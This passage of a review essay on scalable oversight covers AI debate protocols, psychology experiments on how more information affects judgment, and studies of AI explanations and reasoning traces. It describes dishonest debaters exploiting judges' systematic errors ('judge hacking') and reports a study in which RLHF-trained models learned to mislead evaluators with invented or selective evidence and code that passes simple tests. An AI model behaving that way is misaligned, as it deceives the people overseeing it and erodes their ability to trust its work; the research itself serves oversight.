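These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) drops this assumption for the honest debater. If a task takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. To check an AI-written contract, for example, a person would judge a small, fixed number of sentences instead of reading it all. The method also works when a person's answers vary from one occasion to the next.

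However, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The companion post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument could be far longer than the AI's own reasoning, because an AI may have learned shortcuts from its training data that people can't follow. Suppose 2²⁰ steps of AI reasoning become 2⁴⁰ steps when written out for people. The judge's reading rises only from 23 bits to 43, but the debaters must write about a trillion steps.

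Recursive debate is meant to avoid writing out every small step. The writer states only the large steps, the challenger disputes one, and the writer breaks only that one into small steps. If there are a million large steps and each contains a million small ones, the writer produces two million steps instead of a trillion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single line, then to how a software library behaves, and finally to which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

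This works only if the challenger can tell which large step is false. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it. Suppose the writer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. The writer divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which one could take far more computing power than either debater has. At most two of the claims are false, so a challenger who picks one at random has at most a two-in-a-million chance of finding a false one, and the writer will almost always win with a false argument.

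Barnes reported in 2020 that obfuscated arguments had also arisen naturally in experiments with debate. One possible remedy in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is to let the challenger set a similar problem whose answer it already knows. In the example, the challenger could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of the writer to find the range that contains a factor. A writer that fails can't credibly claim to have checked the original ranges. But the post also describes problems for which nobody can feasibly create such tests.

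In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The challenger, called the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the mistake. The prover must then find a probability that is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If it can't, the estimator wins. In the prime number example, the estimator could give each range a two-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, but together they make it likely that the number has a factor.

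An honest prover that used the same argument for a number that really is prime would lose too, because the difference between 100% and 99.9998% is too small to establish in a debate. It would need a different argument, such as the quick test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore applies only if the prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. Without one, the debate rejects some true claims, but an honest estimator can still defeat false ones on average. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability differently.

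Some claims may not break down into checkable steps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI could know some truths only from having seen many examples, as an experienced doctor might recognize a disease without being able to say how. It also warns that some false claims may have convincing step-by-step arguments. According to the sketch, cross-examination avoids the second problem but prover-estimator debate does not.

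### When the judge gets the step wrong

If the verdict depends on one step, it can be no more reliable than the judge's decision about that step. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it. In 11 of the 12 failures on logic problems examined in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the AI judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw.

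Having several judges vote can reduce random errors fairly easily, as long as their errors are independent. Repeated checks can also help. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), an AI's answer must pass checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is 20% and the errors are independent, a false claim passes all five of five checks only about 0.03% of the time.

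Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because debaters can learn to exploit them. Suppose people always misjudge the same 0.1% of steps. Someone checking random steps would rarely come across one, but an argument with 2²⁰ steps might contain about a thousand. A dishonest writer could put its false step among them, and a dishonest challenger could point to a true step that people wrongly reject. Judges who are right about 99.9% of steps could then get every verdict wrong. The debaters' choice of step matters more when the method has the judge read less of the argument.

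Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this problem judge hacking. They argue that a protocol has to withstand the worst claims a dishonest debater could steer toward, so good average performance isn't enough. They think juries with diverse members might help, but that a majority vote would preserve any bias most members share. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), who summarize this argument in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the claim about majority votes by giving most of a panel of identical AI judges the same false belief. Majority voting preserved the error, and larger panels didn't help.

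*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests building judges' systematic errors into the rules of the debate. If people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, the challenger may change the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. The writer can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

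It is hard to decide which questions the fraction should refer to. People might be wrong about very few of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. A commenter on the post added that the challenger could use its whole allowance on the few questions that matter to the dispute, which would defeat many true claims, and asked how anyone could measure ε without an answer key. One reply was to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions. Another was to raise ε until the AI stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly, which would make the safety margin roughly the largest that still allows useful progress.

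## Experiments on amount of information and human judgment before AI

Debate theory shows how little a judge could read, but not what people do with more information. Psychologists began testing this in the 1960s. They gave people more and more facts about a patient, a horse race or a company and recorded how accurate and confident their judgments were.

### Flat accuracy and rising confidence

Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had 32 people read a case study, in parts, of a 29-year-old man called "Joseph Kidd". Eight participants were clinical psychologists, 18 were graduate students in psychology and six were undergraduates. The first part introduced Kidd as a war veteran who worked in a floral decorating studio. The others covered his childhood, his school and college years, and his life from the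 army onward. After each part, participants answered the same 25 questions, making clinical judgments about Kidd's personality, and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right.

| After reading | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 26% | 33% |
| Parts 1–2 | 23% | 39% |
| Parts 1–3 | 28% | 46% |
| All four parts | 28% | 53% |

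Accuracy didn't rise significantly, but confidence rose by 20 points. By the end, more than 90% of the participants were overconfident. The psychologists' results didn't differ significantly from the students'.

This is weaker evidence for a plateau than it appears, because all the questions were about one man and accuracy never got far above guessing. People may not have been able to use the case study well, or it may have contained little that would help anyone answer the questions. The reading test that Michael and colleagues used for debates doesn't have this problem, because people with unlimited time could find the answers in the story.

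Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, reported an experiment with eight expert handicappers, people who estimate horses' chances in a race. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables they most wanted from a list of 88, which included facts about a horse's recent performances. They then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races, first with five variables and then with each larger set. According to Collins, in *Additional information*, they expected to pick the winner 19% of the time with five variables and did so 17% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten horses. With 40 variables they were still right 17% of the time, but their confidence had risen to over 30%.

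Although average accuracy stayed flat, three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. When the handicappers ranked the same race twice, their two rankings also differed more if they had more variables. The extra variables may therefore have been somewhat useful, but people may have lost the benefit by applying them inconsistently.

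In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of the studies in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games without knowing which teams were playing. They started with six performance measures for each team, such as average yards gained, and received six more at a time until they had 30. Accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, and confidence from 68% to 79%.

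If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the first six measures added about 2 percentage points each and the other 24 added less than 0.2 each. Thirty independent clues of equal quality would have raised accuracy to about 77%. Football statistics overlap, since a team that gains many yards also tends to score many points, and overlap alone could produce a plateau like this. Tsai and colleagues instead emphasize that people have limited ability to use additional information and don't allow for this when they judge their own confidence.

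Slovic's handicappers began with the five variables they valued most, and the football fans began with six measures, so neither experiment shows how accuracy changes between zero and five clues, where most of the improvement may have occurred. In both experiments, and in Oskamp's, the same people answered the same questions repeatedly. They may have stuck to their first answers, which would keep accuracy from changing, or become more confident because they had thought about the question several times.

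Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025), in *Information Illusion*, avoided this repetition by using a different stock for each amount of information. They asked 196 business students to forecast three stock prices three months ahead. For one stock, the students saw a price chart and past returns. For another, they also saw accounting figures, and for a third, they saw all of this plus details such as the number of employees and the headquarters' location. With more information, students felt they had more of what they needed, but their forecasts became no more accurate. Stock prices are hard to predict from public information, so there was little room for improvement. Feeling better informed also didn't make the students expect to win the forecasting competition, and the less overconfident ones lowered their expectations.

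More information may raise people's confidence because they mostly count the evidence on their own side. In the experiments in *Reasons for Confidence*, people answered general-knowledge questions and wrote down reasons for or against their answers. Their confidence depended mainly on the amount and strength of the evidence for the answer they had chosen. Only writing down reasons against that answer improved their calibration. More information gives people more evidence for a first impression, even if it contains just as much evidence against it.

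### Facts that lower accuracy

*The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) reports four experiments on predicting professional basketball games. All participants saw statistics such as the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half also saw the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident but less accurate, because they paid less attention to the statistics and tended to bet on familiar teams even when the statistics favored the opponent. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

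A team name takes a second to read, so the amount of reading can't explain this loss. The name reminds fans of everything they know about the team, and they give those memories too much weight. This is overload, but showing less text wouldn't prevent it unless the experimenter left out the name.

Irrelevant facts can also weaken the influence of relevant ones. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley called this the dilution effect in 1981. For example, people who learn that a student studies 31 hours a week will predict high grades. If they also learn how often the student plays tennis, they tend to predict grades closer to the average, although tennis is unrelated to grades.

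One explanation is that people average pieces of information when they should combine them. Suppose half of an AI's outputs are wrong, and a critique alone would make an evaluator 90% sure that a particular output is wrong. An irrelevant remark alone would leave the evaluator at 50%. An evaluator who averages the critique with one irrelevant remark would be 70% sure, and one who averages it with three would be 60% sure. An ideal reasoner would stay at 90% no matter how many irrelevant remarks were added.

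In this example the evaluator still rejects the output, only with less confidence. Dilution can change the verdict when the evaluator initially leans toward accepting the output. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the undiluted critique raises the probability of an error from 20% to 69%, so the evaluator rejects the output. If one irrelevant remark dilutes the critique to the strength of a 70% clue, the probability rises only to 37%, and the evaluator accepts a wrong output.

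Dilution can't fully explain what Hall and colleagues found, because it makes people less sure, while the team names made fans more sure. The fans thought the names were useful. People may also assume filler is useful, because someone who mentions a fact in conversation usually thinks it matters. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that dilution was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions to someone else, perhaps because they tried harder to use all the information. Asking evaluators to justify their verdicts may therefore make it harder for them to ignore irrelevant material.

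### When more information helps

In other experiments, more information improved accuracy. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, had some people estimate quantities and others give a low and a high value that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With more information, the estimates became more accurate and the ranges wider. The ranges were still too narrow, but overconfidence fell. Perhaps people who see several clues notice that the clues conflict, while people with one clue follow it.

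*Does More Information Lead to Better Informing?* (Handzic, 2001) describes a later experiment by Peterson and Pitz in which students predicted baseball teams' results. More information made the students more accurate and more confident. Whether more information makes people overconfident may therefore depend partly on the question. A person can become more confident that one team will win while recognizing that the score could vary widely.

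*The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) examined people who had some control over how much information they collected before making an estimate. Those who were more actively open-minded, meaning more willing to look for evidence against their own views, tended to collect more information and make better estimates. This doesn't prove that the extra information made their estimates better, since they may also have used it better.

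The order in which people receive information probably explains some of the disagreement. Slovic's handicappers chose their most valued variables first, so they considered the last 20 less important. If they had received the variables in random order, their accuracy would probably have risen as they went from five variables to 40, because the useful ones would have been spread throughout. Both results could be correct, since more evidence may help evaluators a lot if they start with an arbitrary selection but only a little if they start with the best evidence.

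More information also helps only if the outcome is predictable enough. An extra fact about a company can't improve a three-month stock forecast much if the price depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet. Plous adds that overconfidence is greatest when accuracy is near chance and smallest when accuracy is around 80%. Oskamp's questions were very hard, so his experiment was likely to show a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

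People also need to know how much to rely on each clue. Plous reports that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who all regularly find out whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence. More information should be more useful to people who have learned from such feedback which parts to trust.

### The inverted U in financial judgment

Researchers who study "information load" often claim that performance follows an inverted U, rising with the amount of information up to an optimum and then falling. The idea owes much to an experiment that Siegfried Streufert and Harold Schroder published in 1965, in which groups played a tactical game about invading an island. The number of decisions that built on one another rose and then fell as the groups received more information. Groups of more abstract thinkers made more of these linked decisions than groups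 of less abstract thinkers, but both peaked at the same amount of information. The number of linked decisions doesn't measure their quality, since people can link bad decisions together.

Accounting researchers applied the idea to tasks with a right answer. In a typical experiment, people see financial figures for several companies and predict which went bankrupt. The results of Casey's 1980 experiment with loan officers, which Handzic summarizes, came close to an inverted U. Officers with a moderate amount of information were significantly more accurate than those with less, but a third group with more information still didn't show the same gain.

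*The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels* (Chewning and Harrell, 1990) studied how many pieces of information people used, and how good their decisions were, when judging whether companies were in financial distress. Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999) list it among the experiments in which overload lowered decision quality. Other researchers have cited it, along with similar work, as evidence that six to eight pieces of information is optimal. But using only some of the available information isn't a mistake in itself, since the handicappers were as accurate with five variables as with 40. Some experiments in this field also measure decision quality by whether people are consistent or agree with one another, which doesn't show that their answers are correct.

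Reviewers disagree about what a 1980 experiment by Doug Snowball found. Speier and colleagues cite it as evidence that information overload lowers decision quality, while Handzic lists it among experiments with negligible effects on accuracy. Across the studies in Handzic's survey, as the amount of information increased, performance sometimes rose and then fell, sometimes fell steadily and sometimes didn't change.

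Hwang and Lin (1999), in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, combined 31 experiments from 18 studies of bankruptcy prediction. They distinguished between diversity, such as adding profits to a table of sales, and repetition, such as adding sales figures for more years, and found that both lowered accuracy. This is the broadest evidence that extra information can reduce accuracy in this task, but an average decline doesn't show that accuracy first rises and then falls.

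Comparing amounts of information across experiments is also risky, because the experiments differ in other ways. Lin and Hwang (2000), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of task properties on business failure prediction*, report that accuracy in this field ranged from 41% to 93%. Every task property they tested made a significant difference. If researchers who supplied more figures also tended to choose harder companies, the extra figures could appear to reduce accuracy even if they did not.

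Handzic's own experiment did assign the amount of information at random. In it, 28 graduate students played the manager of an ice cream firm at Bondi Beach in Sydney and set the next day's production for 30 days. Half saw one clue to demand, while the others saw three: temperature, sunshine and the number of visitors. A statistical formula could explain 66% of the variation in demand with one clue and 87% with all three. But the students with three clues did worse. Their errors averaged 1.15 times those from simply predicting that tomorrow's sales would equal today's, compared with 0.94 times for students with one clue.

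The students had no training in how to combine the clues and no payment for doing well. The result is also less certain than it appears, because Handzic treated the 420 decisions in each group as independent when they came from only 14 people. The effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.034) even under that assumption, and a few poor forecasters could have produced much of the difference.

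Time pressure could explain some of the conflicting results. Hahn, Lawson and Lee found in 1992 that decision quality kept rising with more information when people had enough time, but rose and then fell under time pressure. The model of an evaluator who has time to read only three documents can produce the same kind of fall.

The inverted U describes some tasks reasonably well, especially when time is short, but the experiments don't support a general optimum such as six or eight. Confidence doesn't always rise with more information either. Most of the accounting experiments that measured confidence found no significant effect of information load.

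### Judging AI outputs

People in these experiments mostly predicted uncertain outcomes. Even someone who made perfect use of every statistic would often pick the wrong winner of a horse race. People evaluating AI outputs can often do much better, because the right answer already exists and enough evidence may settle it. For example, running a program can show that it crashes. A plateau at 67% for football predictions therefore doesn't imply that evaluators of code or story questions will stop improving at a similar level. They may also improve suddenly when they reach a decisive passage, while people reading a list of football statistics are unlikely to.

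Nobody had written the clues in these experiments to persuade the participants. A team's average yards can suggest the wrong winner, but other statistics may suggest the right one, so some of the errors cancel. When an AI defends a wrong answer, all of its arguments may support that answer. More material could then lower accuracy even if the evaluator has time to read everything carefully. But an AI with the right answer could pick out the most useful fact and explain why it matters, which the handicappers had to work out for themselves.

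The rise in confidence seems more likely to carry over to judging AI outputs, because it comes partly from how people assess their own knowledge, and longer AI explanations can also raise confidence. Evaluators' feeling that they have seen enough is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence to provide. It would be better to test whether extra evidence makes them more accurate on outputs with known answers.

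An experiment on legal judgment comes somewhat closer to reviewing AI outputs, because people read about a case and gave a verdict on it. In Dickert's *The more the better?*, 90 people judged whether the perpetrators in eight real cases had acted with premeditation, and their answers were compared with the rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. People with legal training were more accurate, and the amount of information they received didn't change this advantage. More information produced stronger emotional reactions. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that an evaluator's training can matter whether the case file is short or long.

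## Experiments that vary the length of AI explanations

A longer explanation of a wrong AI answer may only give the evaluator more reasons to accept it. Experimenters have tested this effect by varying an explanation's length, its structure, or whether people see it.

### Length and confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested length most directly, in an experiment that combined three explanation lengths with three levels of stated certainty. Each of the 179 participants rated an AI model's answers to 40 questions. Two groups judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and a third judged answers to trivia questions. The table gives the median word count of each version.

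| Questions and model | Certainty only | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, GPT-3.5 | 9 | 34 | 115 |
| Exam questions, PaLM 2 | 9 | 24 | 64 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 9 | 24 | 95 |

People were more confident in the AI's answers when the explanations were longer. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is a difference with how likely they are if there is none. The Bayes factor was 25 when they compared long explanations with short ones, and more than 100 when they compared short explanations with bare statements of certainty.

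Long explanations didn't improve discrimination, which is people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with statements of certainty alone. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did.

Most participants probably couldn't have checked a longer explanation. In the exam experiments, they also chose their own answers after reading the AI's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. Someone who can't follow a 34-word physics explanation is unlikely to follow a 115-word one. As in Oskamp's case study, accuracy stayed flat near the level of guessing, so the experiment doesn't show how length would affect people who know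 the subject.

Brief statements of certainty helped people judge AI answers more than hundred-word explanations did, but only when the stated certainty was accurate. Each model assigns an internal probability to its answer, and these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (0.75 to 0.78). Steyvers and colleagues selected the ratings in which the stated certainty happened to match this probability. In those cases, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high probability to suit the same data. Participants could better tell when the AI was likely to be wrong, but their own exam answers became no more accurate.

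Stated confidence can also mislead people. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people answered yes-or-no questions, then saw an AI's answer and revised their own. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Adding the AI's stated confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy further, but people's overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, compared with 4.2 when they saw only the answer. The AI models in this experiment were themselves overconfident, so their stated confidence was unreliable.

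### Rules and new concepts

The exam questions required knowledge that most participants lacked. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by having participants check whether an AI's recommendation followed from its explanation. The imaginary AI recommended food or medicine to aliens, about whom nobody has any prior knowledge. Its explanation was a list of rules about what an alien needs in different circumstances.

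Extra rules mostly give the reader more to search through. A new concept is more demanding because the reader must work it out before applying the rule that uses it. In one example, "windy" meant that the alien was coughing or checking the news, and another rule used "windy" to determine what to recommend. Readers needed every new concept in these experiments to reach the answer. The table shows the extra time implied by each team's regressions for people who answered correctly.

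| Change | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 lines of rules | 26 to 30 seconds | 8 to 9 seconds |
| From 1 to 5 new concepts | 18 to 34 seconds | about 24 seconds |

People took 8 to 15 seconds longer when the explanation named a concept and defined it separately than when it spelled out the concept in each rule. The named version has shorter rules, but the reader has to move between more lines. Breaking an argument into smaller pieces may therefore make it slower to check.

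The effects on accuracy were less consistent. In the medicine version of Narayanan and colleagues' experiments, more lines lowered accuracy (p = 0.0001) and more new concepts raised it (p = 0.0004). Both results remain significant after a strict correction for the 30 effects tested. The effects in the food version were in the same direction but were not significant after the correction. Lage and colleagues later found that no change to the explanation significantly affected accuracy, and the small effect of extra lines was positive, so their experiments did not reproduce the one sign of overload, the drop in accuracy with more lines.

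These experiments were unlikely to produce overload. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so they could spend longer on a harder explanation instead of making mistakes. Under a strict time limit, needing an extra 30 seconds to read could easily have led to errors. Lage and colleagues also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 recruits. This may have removed the people most likely to get lost in a long explanation.

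The type of question mattered much more than the length of the explanation. Lage and colleagues sometimes asked whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering these questions correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds of correctly working out a recommendation from the rules. An explanation short enough for one kind of check may be too hard to use for another.

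Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that people were worse at noticing and correcting a model's large mistakes when they could see how it worked, apparently because of information overload. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model that used either two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms. Some could see how the model weighed each feature, while others saw only its estimate. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates. The finding about mistakes compares visible workings with hidden ones, so it doesn't show that people catch fewer mistakes with eight features than with two.

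### Explanations compared with none

Explanations can raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a question and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. Participants made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

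The explanation helped most when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. But it could suggest a rule that GPT-4 didn't follow. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because they expected GPT-4 to judge police work dangerous.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about evaluators, because participants predicted GPT-4's answers and didn't judge whether those answers were right. As in Oskamp's experiment, answering the same questions again may also have raised participants' confidence.

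Experiments on decisions made with AI advice give mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. Someone who was right 60% of the time would then be right about 63.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from no effect to a 33% increase in the odds. Explanations didn't measurably reduce people's ability to override wrong advice.

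In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied decisions about tutoring, likewise found that written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who received an AI explanation relied on the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors than people who had only the source document.

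How persuasive an explanation is, whether readers can check it and how often the AI is right could all contribute to these differences.

### Long reasoning traces

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. A trace can be far longer than an ordinary explanation. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences, or about 156 per trace. A trace may contain false starts and corrections, so the reader has to keep track of which statements still hold. It also may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

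In a survey by Chen and colleagues, nine experienced users looked for errors in an example trace. Many described such traces as too long, repetitive and badly organized, and some couldn't connect the conclusions to their premises. This is evidence that people feel overloaded, but the survey didn't measure whether a shorter text would have made them more accurate. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) collected ratings of mental effort and ease of understanding for full traces, summaries and explanations written afterward, but a text that is unpleasant to read can still help someone reach the right verdict.

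In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured how accurately high school graduates judged AI answers to very hard math, physics and chemistry problems. Half of the answers were correct. Each condition had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The last column of the table, d′, is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | Discrimination (d′) |
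|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against improve discrimination. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The full trace made people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, and its d′ was slightly higher than that of the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments did make people accept fewer wrong answers, which matters more if errors have serious consequences.

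Comparing the full trace with its summary comes closest to testing length alone. Accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the full trace, so there was no sign of overload. But each condition had only about 200 judgments, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Even the gap of almost 7 points between the full trace and the answer alone could be.

The effect of a trace may also depend on what the evaluator already knows. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged the answer correctly 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% of the time with the full trace. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged correctly 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. A long trace might distract someone who could have judged the answer without it, but these subgroups are too small to show that it does.

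People's ratings of the traces were a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. When they found a full trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. Confusing traces may have helped people recognize wrong answers. People may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided to reject the answer.

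*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting an AI's reasoning. The 50 participants looked for errors that the researchers had inserted into some of the texts. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of correct texts. When the AI first wrote a plan and then carried it out, these figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, although more people preferred this format overall.

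The false alarm rates are consistent with about two errors in 26 judgments for plain reasoning and five in 26 for the planned version, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference in finding the faulty step is much larger. However, the texts averaged fewer than four steps, and the formats differed in wording and detail as well as structure. The experiment suggests that extra structure doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find, but it can't show how people cope with 156 sentences.

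### When checking is worth the effort

An explanation may fail to reduce over-reliance on AI because people decide checking it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people compare the drawbacks of checking, doing the task themselves, and trusting the AI. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the best option.

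Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an evaluator considers a missed error as bad as ten minutes of extra work. Accepting every answer unread is then as bad, on average, as two extra minutes of work per answer. Doing the task from scratch takes six minutes. If an explanation cuts the time needed for a check to three minutes, the evaluator still accepts everything and accuracy stays at 80%. If a better explanation cuts it to one and a half minutes, the evaluator starts checking, and accuracy rises to 100%, assuming that a check catches every error.

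This is a threshold for one person, but it may again not show up in a group average. Suppose some evaluators don't mind a missed error at all, others mind it as much as 20 minutes of work, and the rest are spread evenly in between. The table compares the single evaluator with the group average.

| Time needed to check | One evaluator's accuracy | Group's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80% | 80% |
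| 3 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| 1.5 minutes | 100% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 minutes | 100% | 97.5% |

When checking takes less than four minutes, the group's accuracy rises linearly as checking gets quicker. The threshold concerns the effort of checking, which doesn't depend in any fixed way on the explanation's length. A longer explanation could make an answer quicker to check if it adds a missing step, or slower if it adds three paragraphs of background.

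Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. This supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Lim and colleagues summarize the work as showing that people verify only when the effort is low enough. That sounds like a threshold, which group averages at a few levels of difficulty can't confirm. To test for one, researchers would need to give each person many mazes and vary the effort of checking in small steps.

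The effort of checking could explain why written reasoning increased over-reliance in *AI Knows Best?* while highlighting didn't. Highlighting points readers to something they can check at a glance, but a paragraph of reasoning takes time to read and can sound convincing even to readers who don't check it. Effort explains less when people lack the knowledge to check at all, as with most of the exam questions that Steyvers and colleagues used. Paying those participants more, or giving them more time, might not have helped much.

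Training can also change how hard an AI's errors are to find. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that because people prefer longer, more detailed explanations, this training may produce overly convincing ones. A model could get high ratings for correct answers, but also for wrong answers whose mistakes take too long to find.

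*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged models' outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using reading questions and programming tasks. Evaluators had about three to ten minutes to judge each output. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks but persuaded evaluators more often. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. Some of the trained models' wrong answers cited invented or selective evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators were likely to try.

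This experiment changed the outputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a longer explanation. It does suggest that a review time that is long enough for one model may be too short for a later model trained on the reviewers' ratings. After such training, developers would need to measure reviewers' accuracy again on outputs with known answers, because higher ratings could mean that the model has become more accurate or only more convincing.

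## Experiments that add documents, quotations and search results

Documents, quotations and search results come from outside the model, unlike its explanations, so they can contradict its answer. But someone has to choose which of them an evaluator sees, and the evaluator has to read them and understand what they imply.

### Adding parts of an AI's work

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of people who judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of an AI assistant's work. For each sentence, the assistant went through five steps:

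1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It copied out the most relevant quotations, usually a couple of sentences long.
4. It explained whether the quotations supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

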